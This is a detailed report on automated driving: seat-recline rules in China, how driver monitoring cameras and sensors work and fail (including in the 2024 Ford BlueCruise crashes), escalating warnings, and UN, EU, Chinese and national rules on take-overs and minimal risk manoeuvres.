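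The stricter proposal came on 10 October, when the ministry and three other government bodies published a draft notice on car design and testing. It covers zero-gravity and other large-angle seats, swivel seats and seats that fold into a bed. According to *China drafts new rules for cars* (2026), carmakers would have to use technical means to make these functions unavailable while someone is driving the car, so a warning in the manual would no longer be enough. They would also have to assess crash safety, the risk of trapping someone, how reliably the adjusters lock, and whether a moving seat could press other controls.

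New models would have to comply from 1 January 2027. Makers of already approved models would have until 1 July 2027 to submit their evidence. After that date, makers that had not submitted it and whose cars had a safety hazard would have to stop production and recall the cars.

The carmakers' association welcomed the draft, according to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026). One carmaker told Huxiu that its cars already return the seat upright in Drive, another said it could add this through a software update, and others said they had no plans to change anything. Huxiu reads the draft as requiring every seat to return upright in Drive, but preventing the car from setting off while a seat is reclined would also seem to comply.

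At a press conference on 20 October, the ministry said it would study the comments on the notice and speed up issuing the final text, IT之家 reports. The comment period closed on 10 November. Anyone designing a car for China should check whether the final text sets the angle at which an ordinary reclined seat becomes a large-angle seat, and whether it covers passengers. Without a set angle, a driver could lean back to 45 degrees using the normal buttons. The crash evidence supports covering passengers, but their posture has no direct effect on supervision, so a passenger seat with proven protection when reclined could reasonably be exempt.

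The ban fits the evidence well at Level 2 and Level 3. A driver at those levels may have to act within seconds, and few people seem to want to lie flat in a moving car anyway. The ban is harder to justify at Level 4. At the press conference, the ministry described it as applying while the vehicle is in motion, which would include a car driving itself with nobody supervising. That would rule out deep recline in the one kind of car where a person can safely sleep through the drive. Crash protection justifies this for today's seats, but once a carmaker can show that its belts and airbags protect someone lying back, there is little reason to keep a Level 4 passenger upright.

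## Monitoring the driver and enforcing attention

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is looking at the road, awake and able to drive. According to *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so these systems have to infer the driver's state from what the hands and eyes are doing.

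A Level 2 system has to check that the driver is watching the road, while a Level 3 system only has to check that the driver is awake, in the seat and able to respond. A Level 4 car has to make the same check as a Level 3 system before it hands back control.

### What each sensor measures

The oldest method is a torque sensor, which detects turning force on the steering wheel. A driver who rests a hand on the wheel without moving it may produce too little force to register, while a sleeping driver's arm may produce enough. Some cars instead use a touch-sensitive rim, which detects contact even without turning force. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

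Ford's Driver Alert System detects drowsiness from uneven steering, so it works only in manual driving, according to the NTSB. The camera that monitored drivers in the two Fords that crashed in 2024 could detect distraction but not drowsiness. When a driver switched on BlueCruise, the car took over the steering and could no longer detect drowsiness.

Cameras aimed at the face estimate which way the head and eyes are pointing. Ford's camera sits on top of the steering column, and its software assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen. Gaze direction is much better evidence of attention than hands on the wheel, but drivers can look straight at an obstacle and still hit it, as some did in the test-track experiments.

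Drowsiness takes longer to measure. A common measure is the share of the past minute or so in which the eyelids were at least 80 per cent closed. If a rested driver blinks 15 times a minute and the eyes are mostly closed for 0.15 seconds each time, the share is about 4 per cent. Three additional closures of two seconds each would raise it to about 14 per cent. But an average over a minute reacts slowly. If the same rested driver fell asleep, the share would be only about 12 per cent after five seconds, by which time a car at 110 km/h would have travelled about 150 metres. To catch sleep, the system also needs a rule for a single long closure.

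Eyelid behavior is an imperfect indicator of drowsiness. UDV's observers counted staring without blinking as a sign of tiredness, but a measure of eyelid closure would classify a staring driver as alert. In the Delft experiment, drivers who rated themselves foggy blinked no differently from fresh ones. A camera can also confuse closed eyes with the lowered eyelids of someone looking down at a screen.

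Seat and belt sensors register whether someone is in the seat and belted. They can detect a driver who climbs into the back but not one who falls asleep in the seat. A backrest angle sensor is more useful because it shows when the driver is in a position suited to sleeping.

| Sensor | Distraction | Drowsiness | Sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering torque or touch | No information about the eyes | Uneven steering, in manual driving only | A lack of input, unless an arm rests on the wheel |
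| Head and gaze camera | Direction of gaze, but not what the driver notices | Nodding, at a late stage | A slumped head |
| Eyelid camera | None | Long blinks, over a minute or more | A long closure, within seconds |
| Seat and belt | An empty seat or open belt | None | A posture that makes sleep likely |

### The camera's view of a reclined driver

Reclining the seat moves the driver's face away from where the camera is aimed. For example, a camera on the steering column might normally be 60 centimetres in front of the driver's eyes and 25 below them. When the driver leans back to 60 degrees, the eyes drop by 28 centimetres and move back by 31. The face is then 40 per cent further from the camera, and the line from the camera to the eyes has swung down by about 25 degrees, so the face may be at the edge of the picture or behind the hub of the wheel. If the head stays in line with the trunk,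 it also tips back by 35 degrees, and the camera captures more of the chin and less of the eyes. A driver who turns sideways to sleep may hide both eyes.

At 38 degrees of recline, the line shifts by only about 10 degrees, which a camera with a reasonably wide view should cover. This is another argument for capping recline below 40 degrees wherever the driver still has a role. A camera near the mirror would have a different view, so carmakers have to check each combination of camera and seat.

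As a simple safeguard, the car can use the backrest sensor to prevent the automation from starting if the seat is reclined too far for the camera to track the driver. A driver cannot supervise from a fully reclined seat, whatever the other sensors detect. According to Canada's federal police, the RCMP (2020), police in Alberta received a report in July 2020 of a Tesla travelling at more than 140 km/h with both front seats fully reclined and both occupants apparently asleep.

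### From the first reminder to the lockout

When the monitor detects a lapse, the car issues a series of warnings that become harder to ignore. The table compares two Level 2 systems. Tesla's Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3 relied on steering torque, while BlueCruise in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E tracked the driver's gaze in hands-free mode.

| Stage | Autopilot | BlueCruise, hands-free |
| --- | --- | --- |
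| Trigger | Too little turning force on the wheel | 5 seconds of looking away without a break |
| First reminder | Icon, text and flashing blue light, for up to about 15 seconds | Message and chime (message alone for 3 seconds if the driver is looking at the instruments) |
| Escalation | Red icon and one tone for up to about 10 seconds, then two tones | Continuous sound, then vibration as well |
| Last resort | Continuous tone, car slows down, Autopilot stays off for the rest of the drive | Car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop |

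Warnings start gently to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving, but a silent icon does nothing for a driver who is looking elsewhere or asleep. In Mueller and colleagues' study, when Autopilot's reminders escalated, the silent stage had lasted 13 seconds on average and the single-tone stage lasted another 3. A car at 110 km/h travels about half a kilometre in those 16 seconds. The sequences that ended in a lockout took roughly 9 seconds more, though in three cases the software went straight from the silent reminder to the lockout.

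A lockout, which disables the system for the rest of the trip, is the only stage that penalizes the driver after the event. It might deter someone who misuses the system on purpose, whereas warnings alone may not. Slowing the car down is meant for drivers who are unable or unwilling to respond, and it creates hazards of its own.

### Two drivers the system rated as attentive

The fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 show that a camera can work as designed and still miss a distracted driver. Both cars were travelling at more than 115 km/h. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h), because it feared false alarms and sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this. The emergency braking was also unlikely to work in those conditions.

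On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio at night when the car ahead swerved round a stationary Honda. The Mach-E hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) and killed the Honda's driver, who was impaired by alcohol. The Mach-E's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

The monitoring system recorded where the driver looked during the last five seconds. It reset its distraction timer whenever he looked ahead for at least 0.2 seconds.

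| Where the driver looked | Duration | Distraction timer afterwards | Total time looking away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but the timer never passed 1.6 seconds, and it needed to reach 5 to trigger a warning. The software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each individual glance at the screen was also shorter than the 2-second maximum recommended in the guidelines for in-car devices from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

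Eight days later in Philadelphia, a Mach-E hit two stationary cars in a work zone on Interstate 95 at 3:16 a.m. and killed their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph where the limit was 45 mph. The Mach-E's driver had drunk alcohol and may also have been affected by cannabis. The monitoring system recorded her eyes as directed at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, yet she did not brake or steer. A picture taken two seconds before impact shows her eyes open and a rectangular object in her hand, which the NTSB thinks was probably a phone.

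Investigators put another person in the Philadelphia driver's position in an identical car. Every time he looked at a phone held in line with the road, the system classified him as looking at the road. The software worked out the direction of his gaze but not how far away he was looking, and the camera's position kept the phone out of view. The Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without triggering a warning. Nobody can show that she was reading it when she crashed, and her impairment alone might explain why she did not react.

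### A timer that resets and a running total

If a driver at 110 km/h repeatedly looked at the screen for 1.6 seconds and at the road for 0.4, a pattern like the one in San Antonio, Ford's timer would reset every two seconds and never trigger a warning. In one minute, the car would travel 1.8 kilometres, and the driver would be looking away from the road for 48 of the 60 seconds.

Monitoring systems can also add up the time a driver spends looking away from the road. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, requires a warning once this total reaches 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count restarts only when the driver looks at the road for at least 2 seconds. The same driver would reach 9.6 seconds after 12 seconds of driving, so the warning would come 0.4 seconds into the next glance at the screen.

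It is less certain that a running total would have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver had received two warnings for longer lapses, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. If he responded to the second by watching the road for 2 seconds, a Euro NCAP count would have restarted and reached 5 seconds at most by the time of the crash. If he did not, the count would have been at least 9 seconds, and a warning might have come in the last few seconds or not at all.

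The two warnings, 21 seconds apart, were a clearer sign of trouble, but the system issued the second as if it were the first. Mueller and colleagues suggest investigating systems that take account of how often a driver has already been warned on the trip and how far those warnings escalated. Such a system could have skipped the gentle stage in San Antonio or ended hands-free driving.

Any running total also needs a minimum length for a look at the road to count. A minimum of two seconds is far better than 0.2 seconds, but drivers who look up from another activity can need longer than that to understand the traffic around them. A longer minimum would catch more lapses, but it would also trigger more warnings for drivers who had only checked a mirror or a road sign.

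### A month with Autopilot's reminders

Warnings also change behaviour over time. Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and MIT, lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. Twelve were men, and their average age was 39. The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Ninety-eight per cent of the warnings ended at the first, silent stage. Seventy-two escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

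| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 | |
| Share of warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% | |

One reading is that drivers learned to satisfy the system. IIHS's president, David Harkey, argued that people who learn that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that. The last row of the table supports this. In the first week, most warnings went to drivers who were holding the wheel but not moving it enough, but by the fourth week most went to drivers who had let go. Drivers who let go again after a warning ended also did so about a second sooner than in the first week. In the period around the initial reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time on non-driving activities than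 before.

The results may also mean that firm safeguards can teach better habits. Drivers responded before the warnings escalated, and long lapses became rarer. Lockouts fell from nine to one, and the driver responsible for 12 of the 16 lockouts also began responding faster. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the slowdown and lockout deter serious misuse, even among people prone to it.

These readings are compatible, because drivers learned to do what the system enforced. Autopilot required a small input within a set time, and by the fourth week drivers were better at providing it. None of the accepted inputs required them to look at the road. A system that required a sustained look ahead might teach a more useful habit in the same way, although the San Antonio driver's glances show that people can get by with very short looks if the system accepts them.

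The evidence that lockouts have a lasting deterrent effect is weak. Only four drivers were locked out, and three of them tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within 2 seconds. They may not have noticed or understood the message. The study had no comparison group without lockouts, so some of the improvement could have come from drivers getting used to the car. The fall in escalated warnings is statistically significant, but its plausible range is wide, from 23 to 83 per cent.

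It is also unclear whether the drivers became less safe. Their glances away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 percentage points around the initial reminders, but glances at the screen fell by 8, so the time they spent looking at the road hardly changed. The researchers examined only the seconds around each warning, not whole trips. Frequent short lapses may be less dangerous than rare long ones, unless the looks at the road between them are too brief to be useful.

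Silent reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time before a reminder and 56 per cent while it was on. Glances at the central screen, where the message appeared, rose from 12 to 32 per cent. Super Cruise drivers similarly looked at the instruments just as their system handed back the steering. A sound, a seat vibration or a message near the driver's line of sight would avoid this problem.

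### When the camera cannot find the eyes

Tesla has since made a cabin camera its main monitor. The driver who appeared to be asleep on the Trans-Canada Highway in July 2026 was wearing large sunglasses, which hid her eyes from the camera. Carleigh King, who filmed her from another car, told Global News that the road was very busy, with roadworks and wildlife to look out for (*'Mind-blowing': Video reportedly shows driver asleep in self-driving Tesla on B.C. highway*).

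According to Electrek's *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h*, Tesla's manual states that camera monitoring does not work when the driver's eyes are hidden. The car then relies on steering torque, which cannot show whether anyone is awake. Tesla's separate drowsiness warning, which looks for long blinks, yawns and changes in head position, also needs a view of the eyes. A single obstruction can therefore disable the checks for both distraction and sleep.

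No investigator has confirmed Electrek's explanation. Jalopnik's *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* notes that the video does not show whether the driver had a hand on the wheel, and that nobody knows whether she dozed off by accident. It adds that the automation may have saved her and the two children in the car from a crash. That is plausible for those few minutes, but without the automation she might not have fallen asleep or kept driving while tired.

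Carmakers have to plan for sunglasses that hide the driver's eyes from the monitoring camera. Most of these cameras light the face with infrared, which passes through many dark lenses but not all. When the eyes stay hidden, the cautious choice is to treat the driver as unmonitored. The car could show the driver what is blocking the view and, if nothing changes, hand back the steering after a clear warning. Some alert drivers would lose the system on sunny days, but the alternative is to keep steering for someone who may be asleep, as may have happened in the Fairfield crash in October.

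### What the NTSB, Euro NCAP and IIHS ask for

The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot make rules. In letters dated 14 April 2026, it recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 and that Ford improve its own driver monitoring, and it asked both to reply within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). Euro NCAP's standards are also voluntary, but a car must meet them to get a top rating. IIHS similarly rates the safeguards in partial automation.

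| Problem | Fords in the 2024 crashes | NTSB's request | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warnings timed to keep such looks short | Warning after 3 s | Tests how accurately the system follows eyes and head |
| Many short looks away | No warning | Warning for accumulated glances | Warning after 10 s in 30; 2 s on the road to restart | — |
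| Phone in line with the road | Not detected | Tell it apart from a look at the road | Detect it | Tests with a phone-shaped object in the hand |
| Deliberate evasion | — | Minimize misuse | — | Tests resistance to it |

The dashes mark points that the NTSB's comparison does not cover. For the three problems seen in the crashes, the NTSB is asking for roughly what Euro NCAP already tests, but without numerical thresholds. NHTSA can therefore choose its own, and nobody can yet say whether a given car would comply. NHTSA has told the NTSB that it has the expertise to develop performance standards by itself. The European Union has gone further than ratings by requiring distraction warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The requirement applies whether the driver or the automation is steering.

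Even the strictest of these timings would warn a driver who looks away at the worst moment too late. In the example of the broken-down car, the driver has 4.4 seconds to start braking. A 5-second timer would sound too late for the driver to stop. A 3-second timer would leave 1.4 seconds, less than the 2.14 seconds that drivers took on average to take over from Level 2 in experiments. Monitoring helps mainly by making drivers look away less often and for less time, so they are less likely to be looking away when a stopped car appears.

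All three of the NTSB's minimum requirements for monitoring concern distraction, and none mentions closed eyes. A carmaker could meet them with a system that tracks gaze well but has no rule for a driver who has fallen asleep. The NTSB separately repeats an older request for technology that detects alcohol-impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. NHTSA missed a deadline that Congress had already set for requiring such technology.

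The NTSB also credits Ford with checking gaze in both BlueCruise modes and adding steering torque in the hands-on mode, which was better than relying on torque alone. It considers limiting hands-free driving to mapped motorways sensible too, though this limit did not make the system require more attention in the Philadelphia work zone.

### Tesla's tolerance for looking away

Tesla, by contrast, has been loosening its requirements in the United States. Its drivers there have not had to keep their hands on the wheel since it switched to camera monitoring in 2024. In November 2025, Elon Musk told shareholders that the company would in effect allow texting with FSD within one or two months. In December, he said that version 14.2.1 allowed it, depending on the surrounding traffic.

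For Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.2.1 texting and driving*, a reporter tested the system by looking at his phone for about five seconds at a time, well beyond Euro NCAP's limit of three, with glances at the road in between. He received no warning in light or medium traffic. This was one person on a few short drives, so it does not establish what the system allows in general.

In May 2026, Tesla released version 14.3.3 of Full Self-Driving, which gives drivers far fewer reminders to watch the road. Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release* reports that Musk confirmed the change was deliberate. Tesla argues that better software needs less supervision. Fewer reminders may also stop irritated drivers from switching the system off, which would be a benefit if it drives more safely than they do.

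The argument does not account for failures that are rare but severe. Light traffic makes most conflicts less likely, but both fatal BlueCruise crashes involved a stationary car on a quiet road at night. Drivers who get fewer reminders also get less feedback about how long they have been looking away. If the software does not need a supervisor, Tesla could take responsibility for the driving, but it has not done so for these cars.

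The driver's formal duty has not changed. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Tesla's fine print still requires the driver to watch the road, including the 93-year-old in one of its advertisements. She points out that the older people who would benefit most from the system may be the least able to supervise it. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that texting at the wheel remains illegal in 49 US states and that NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain Musk's post about the practice.

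Europe's version is becoming stricter. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, states that sensors check whether drivers have their eyes on the road and their hands free to take the wheel, which makes it impossible to read a newspaper. Repeated inattention leads to a temporary lockout. In November 2026, UA.News reported that RDW had approved an update that warns drivers earlier and requires them to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, where the law allows such speeds. A lapse during a manoeuvre now counts as a full violation. Ten other countries have recognized the approval.

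RDW warned in April that the American and European versions of Tesla's software are not comparable, Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026) reported for Reuters. A difference in crashes between American and European drivers could therefore come from how the cars drive or from how they monitor drivers, so it would not show whether stricter monitoring keeps people more attentive. Tesla could isolate the effect of reminders by varying only the reminders among otherwise identical cars and publishing how long drivers looked away.

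## What the car must do when nobody takes over, and what the law lets the driver do

When a monitoring system detects that the driver is not responding, the car must reach a safer state on its own. For Level 3 cars, the most detailed rules are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The regulation began in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h and has allowed 130 km/h since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a list of amendments, shows that 59 countries and other parties applied the regulation in 2025 and that later supplements did not change its take-over and stopping rules. The United States and China are not among those parties.

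The regulation tells carmakers what the car must do. National law determines what the driver may do meanwhile.

### From the last sign of an awake driver to the stop

Regulation 157 requires the car to issue a take-over request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. The car must also confirm that the driver is available through at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control, each detected within the last 30 seconds. The driver also has to be in an "appropriate driving position", but the regulation gives no backrest angle, so whether a driver leaning back at 45 degrees qualifies depends on what the carmaker can demonstrate to the testing body.

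If the signs are missing, the car must give a distinctive warning at once. After 15 seconds without a reaction, it must issue a take-over request, using light together with sound or vibration. Films and games on the built-in screens stop when the request begins. Within four seconds, the request must get stronger and include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre.

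The table covers a driver who falls asleep while the car is travelling at 130 km/h. It combines the slowest detection the regulation allows with the shortest wait after the request to take over.

| Event | Time since the last signs of an awake driver | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning starts | 30 s | 1.1 km |
| Take-over request starts | 45 s | 1.6 km |
| Request gets stronger | 49 s | 1.8 km |
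| Minimal risk manoeuvre starts, with hazard lights | 55 s | 2.0 km |
| Car stands still in its lane | 64 s | 2.1 km |

The last step assumes braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the car should normally use. A lane change would add time. A monitor that detects closed eyes within a few seconds would remove most of the first 30 seconds.

The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the car must confirm from the direction of the driver's eyes or head that he or she is attentive before the automation ends. Steering firmly, or braking while holding the wheel, also ends the automation. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on and the car must not move again without the driver. The driver cannot use the system again until the car has been restarted.

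### In the lane, on the shoulder or at a rest area

The car must stop in the lowest-risk place it can reach. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, while a slower one may stop where it is.

| Stopping place | What the car must be able to do | Risk to the occupant | Risk to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own lane | Brake and stay in the lane | A fast impact from behind; traffic on both sides when getting out | Drivers behind must brake or swerve |
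| Hard shoulder | Cross one or more lanes safely | A vehicle that drifts off the road; traffic on one side | The lane changes; a car that sticks out of a narrow shoulder |
| Rest area | Leave the motorway and drive among pedestrians and parked cars | Low once the car has parked | Mostly low-speed conflicts on the way in |

A driver approaching a stationary car at 130 km/h needs about 165 metres to stop, assuming two seconds to react and hard braking. Some drivers will react later or brake less hard, and a supervised system may not brake for them, as the Ford crashes of 2024 showed. A Level 3 car that stops in its lane may therefore depend on the driver of a Level 2 car behind it to brake in time, even if that driver is looking at a screen.

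The risk also grows the longer the car stands there. Shanghai's rules for driverless test cars require the operator to send staff to an immobilized car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. In a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, 300 could come up behind the car before the staff set off. A private owner has no such staff and cannot move the car if ill or still asleep.

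If the car is working properly, a rest area is the best place to stop with a sleeping driver. But Regulation 157 covers only roads closed to pedestrians, so a car with no other approval cannot drive itself through a rest area, where people walk. The best place also depends on why the car is stopping. If its sensors are failing, driving ten more kilometres to a rest area may be more dangerous than stopping on the shoulder. If the driver has had a heart attack, getting an ambulance to them matters more than reaching a rest area.

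### Emergencies, planned exits and failures

Some hazards leave no time to ask the driver to take over. When the car can no longer avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared, Regulation 157 requires an emergency manoeuvre. The car brakes as hard as necessary, may also swerve, and drives on afterwards. It may cross a lane marking only if it can sense enough of the traffic around it and swerving is at least as safe as braking.

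The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it operates at. In the example where a car travelling at 110 km/h detects a broken-down car 200 metres ahead, steady braking of 2.3 metres per second squared from the moment of detection would be enough. An approved Level 3 car should therefore avoid that crash whatever the driver is doing. The car must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, but only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Above that, it has to reduce the potential for a collision but not necessarily avoid one.

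For an event known in advance, such as reaching its exit, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, waiting ten seconds and then braking for nine takes about 520 metres. Roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck may not be known in advance, and the car must then issue the request as soon as it detects them.

A severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, is the hardest case. The car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre without the 10-second wait. Under the regulation, it may no longer meet its other requirements, but it should still aim to return control safely to the driver. An awake driver could matter most in this case but would also have the least time to get ready.

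### Supervised systems have different clocks

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers Level 2 systems. It leaves the driver responsible throughout and requires carmakers to design the system to discourage any activity that would be illegal in manual driving. If the driver looks away, the original version requires a warning after 5 seconds, a stronger one 3 seconds later, and an alert to take control within another 5 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start to stop itself within 18 seconds of the driver looking away.

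| | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who watches the road | The car | The driver |
| Looking away | Allowed if the driver stays available | Warning after 5 s |
| When the car starts to stop itself | At least 10 s after the take-over request | At most 10 s after the first stronger warning |
| A stationary car ahead | The system must be able to stop | The system aims to avoid or soften a collision it detects |
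| After repeated failures to respond | Restart needed after each stop | Lockout for the rest of the trip after more than one |

The 10-second limit at Level 3 gives the driver time to return while the car drives safely, but the one at Level 2 restricts how long the car travels with nobody dependable watching the road.

Regulation 171 has some of the gaps that the Ford crashes exposed. A look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds can count as renewed attention, the same minimum that let the San Antonio driver reset his timer. Carmakers must have a strategy for repeated short glances, but the regulation sets no limit on their total. Its numerical deadlines concern the hands and gaze direction. For drowsiness, it requires only a way to assess drivers who have given no input for a long time.

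Later versions let the car do more. The first set of amendments lets cars start manoeuvres themselves and skip some requests to hold the wheel. A second set, adopted in June 2026, extends these manoeuvres beyond motorways and strengthens driver monitoring. The European Transport Safety Council criticized the plan in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky “Level 2++” technology in Europe* (2026). Norway's delegate also worried that supervised systems were getting too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). China's delegate asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe. The chair of the drafting group did not answer that question, replying that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems.

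### What drivers may do while a Level 3 system drives

| Place | Looking away | Sleeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Allowed if the driver can take over without delay | Incompatible with the duty to stay ready |
| United Kingdom | Allowed, including built-in screens but not hand-held phones | The Highway Code tells drivers to stay awake |
| China, pilot cars | Allowed briefly | Drivers must not close their eyes for long |
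| Nevada and Florida | Allowed; the texting bans do not apply | The texting exemptions do not mention it |

Germany's Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls, provided they remain alert enough to take over. They must take over when the car signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. A driver watching a film may therefore still have to notice a burst tyre or a police officer waving cars to the side, which a sleeping driver cannot do. A separate German law of 2021 allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas under remote technical supervision, and their passengers don't have to stay alert or take over.

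In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The protection ends if that person does not respond to a take-over request in time. On journeys where the car needs nobody in charge, the occupants are only passengers, so they could sleep. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

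China is still writing its national law on automated vehicles. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, has nine articles on them, one of which would require new models to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court in September keeps existing traffic law as the basis for compensation. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes that the guidance also preserves claims against carmakers for defects and lets courts order them to hand over driving data.

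In the United States, each state regulates driver conduct. Nevada and Florida exempt people from their texting bans while an automated driving system is driving, but the exemptions do not cover Level 2 systems such as Tesla's. The exemptions also do not address sleep, so the practical limit on sleeping in a Level 3 car may come from the carmaker's instructions and the monitoring system. A person using a Level 2 system is still driving under the law, and sleeping is no more acceptable than in an ordinary car.

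### The new global rules and China's two standards

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules, in two parallel texts, for automated driving well beyond motorway lane keeping. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States and China, which have to write it into their own law before it binds anyone. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

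The rules distinguish between features that need a person to take over and features that do not, according to AutoCrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*. If a feature needs a person, the car must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new term for the safer state at the end of the manoeuvre.

The carmaker must also run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor it after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relied on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a single pass mark. A safety case suits systems that differ widely, but it leaves more for the approving authority to judge than a fixed 10-second rule does. Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the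 US have proposed further work, and final draft amendments are due by January 2029.

China has issued two mandatory standards. One, GB 47955-2026, covers Level 2 systems and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets common requirements for safety design, testing and approval, and its approval draft sorted systems into three tiers, starting with basic single-lane assistance. This year, 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China have such systems, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

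GB 44721-2026 covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, replacing a voluntary standard from 2024. TechNode reports that its subjects include the driving task, communication with the user, safety assurance and remote assistance. The system must drive at least as safely as a "qualified and attentive human driver", according to News18a's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving*. Regulation 157 uses a similar benchmark, a "competent and careful" driver, where it has no specific requirement.

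### Ten seconds and a driver who has been asleep

The 10-second minimum is ample for most awake drivers, who take 2.72 seconds on average in experiments, but too short for many sleeping ones. Tomzig's woken drivers averaged 16.4 seconds (standard deviation 6.4), so if their times were normally distributed, only about one in six would have taken over within ten seconds, though they had 30 seconds and little reason to hurry. Wörle's woken drivers all took over within 15 seconds.

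A longer alarm would solve only part of the problem. Under Regulation 157, a driver who dozes off may get 15 seconds of warning and then a takeover request lasting at least 10 seconds, which is long enough for many people to wake and take the wheel. They would then be driving in the first minutes of sleep inertia, when lane keeping is at its worst. Monitoring eye and head direction cannot detect sleep inertia, because a groggy driver can look straight at the road.

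If lawmakers wanted to give drivers five minutes to recover, a car travelling at 130 km/h would need to issue the takeover request almost 11 kilometres ahead. It could do that for an exit on the map, but not for an accident that has just happened or a sensor that has just failed. In those cases, the car would have to handle the problem alone for five minutes or stop safely and wait, and a car that can always do one or the other is a Level 4 car.

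Forbidding sleep keeps the time a driver needs to take over within what a Level 3 car can provide. A ban can deter people who plan a nap, but it does little about those who nod off without meaning to. The car has to detect their drowsiness early, while a warning may still keep them awake.

### Does Level 3 depend on the driver?

Critics of Level 3 argue that a person who is free to look away cannot be relied on to take over. Google reached that view after filming its employees, and some car executives share it. But those employees were supposed to watch the road, so their lapses are weaker evidence about people who only have to respond to an alarm. Awake people in simulators nearly always respond to alarms, although averages leave out those who never reacted.

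The critics are right only if drivers miss or mishandle take-overs often enough to matter and the car cannot prevent the resulting harm. If the car stops safely every time, an unreliable driver causes delays rather than injuries.

Defenders of Level 3 rely on that point. They see the driver's response as a convenience that avoids an unnecessary stop. Their view holds only if the car can recognize every situation it cannot handle and reach a safe place even with a failed part, and if a startled or groggy driver cannot make a safe situation dangerous by grabbing the wheel.

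An example with invented numbers shows how much safety depends on how the car stops. Suppose an unplanned event requires a take-over once every 100 hours, the car stops in a live lane whenever the driver doesn't respond, and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a serious crash.

| Requests that go unanswered | Serious crashes from stopping |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | One in 10 million hours |
| 1 in 2 | One in 200,000 hours |
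| All | One in 100,000 hours |

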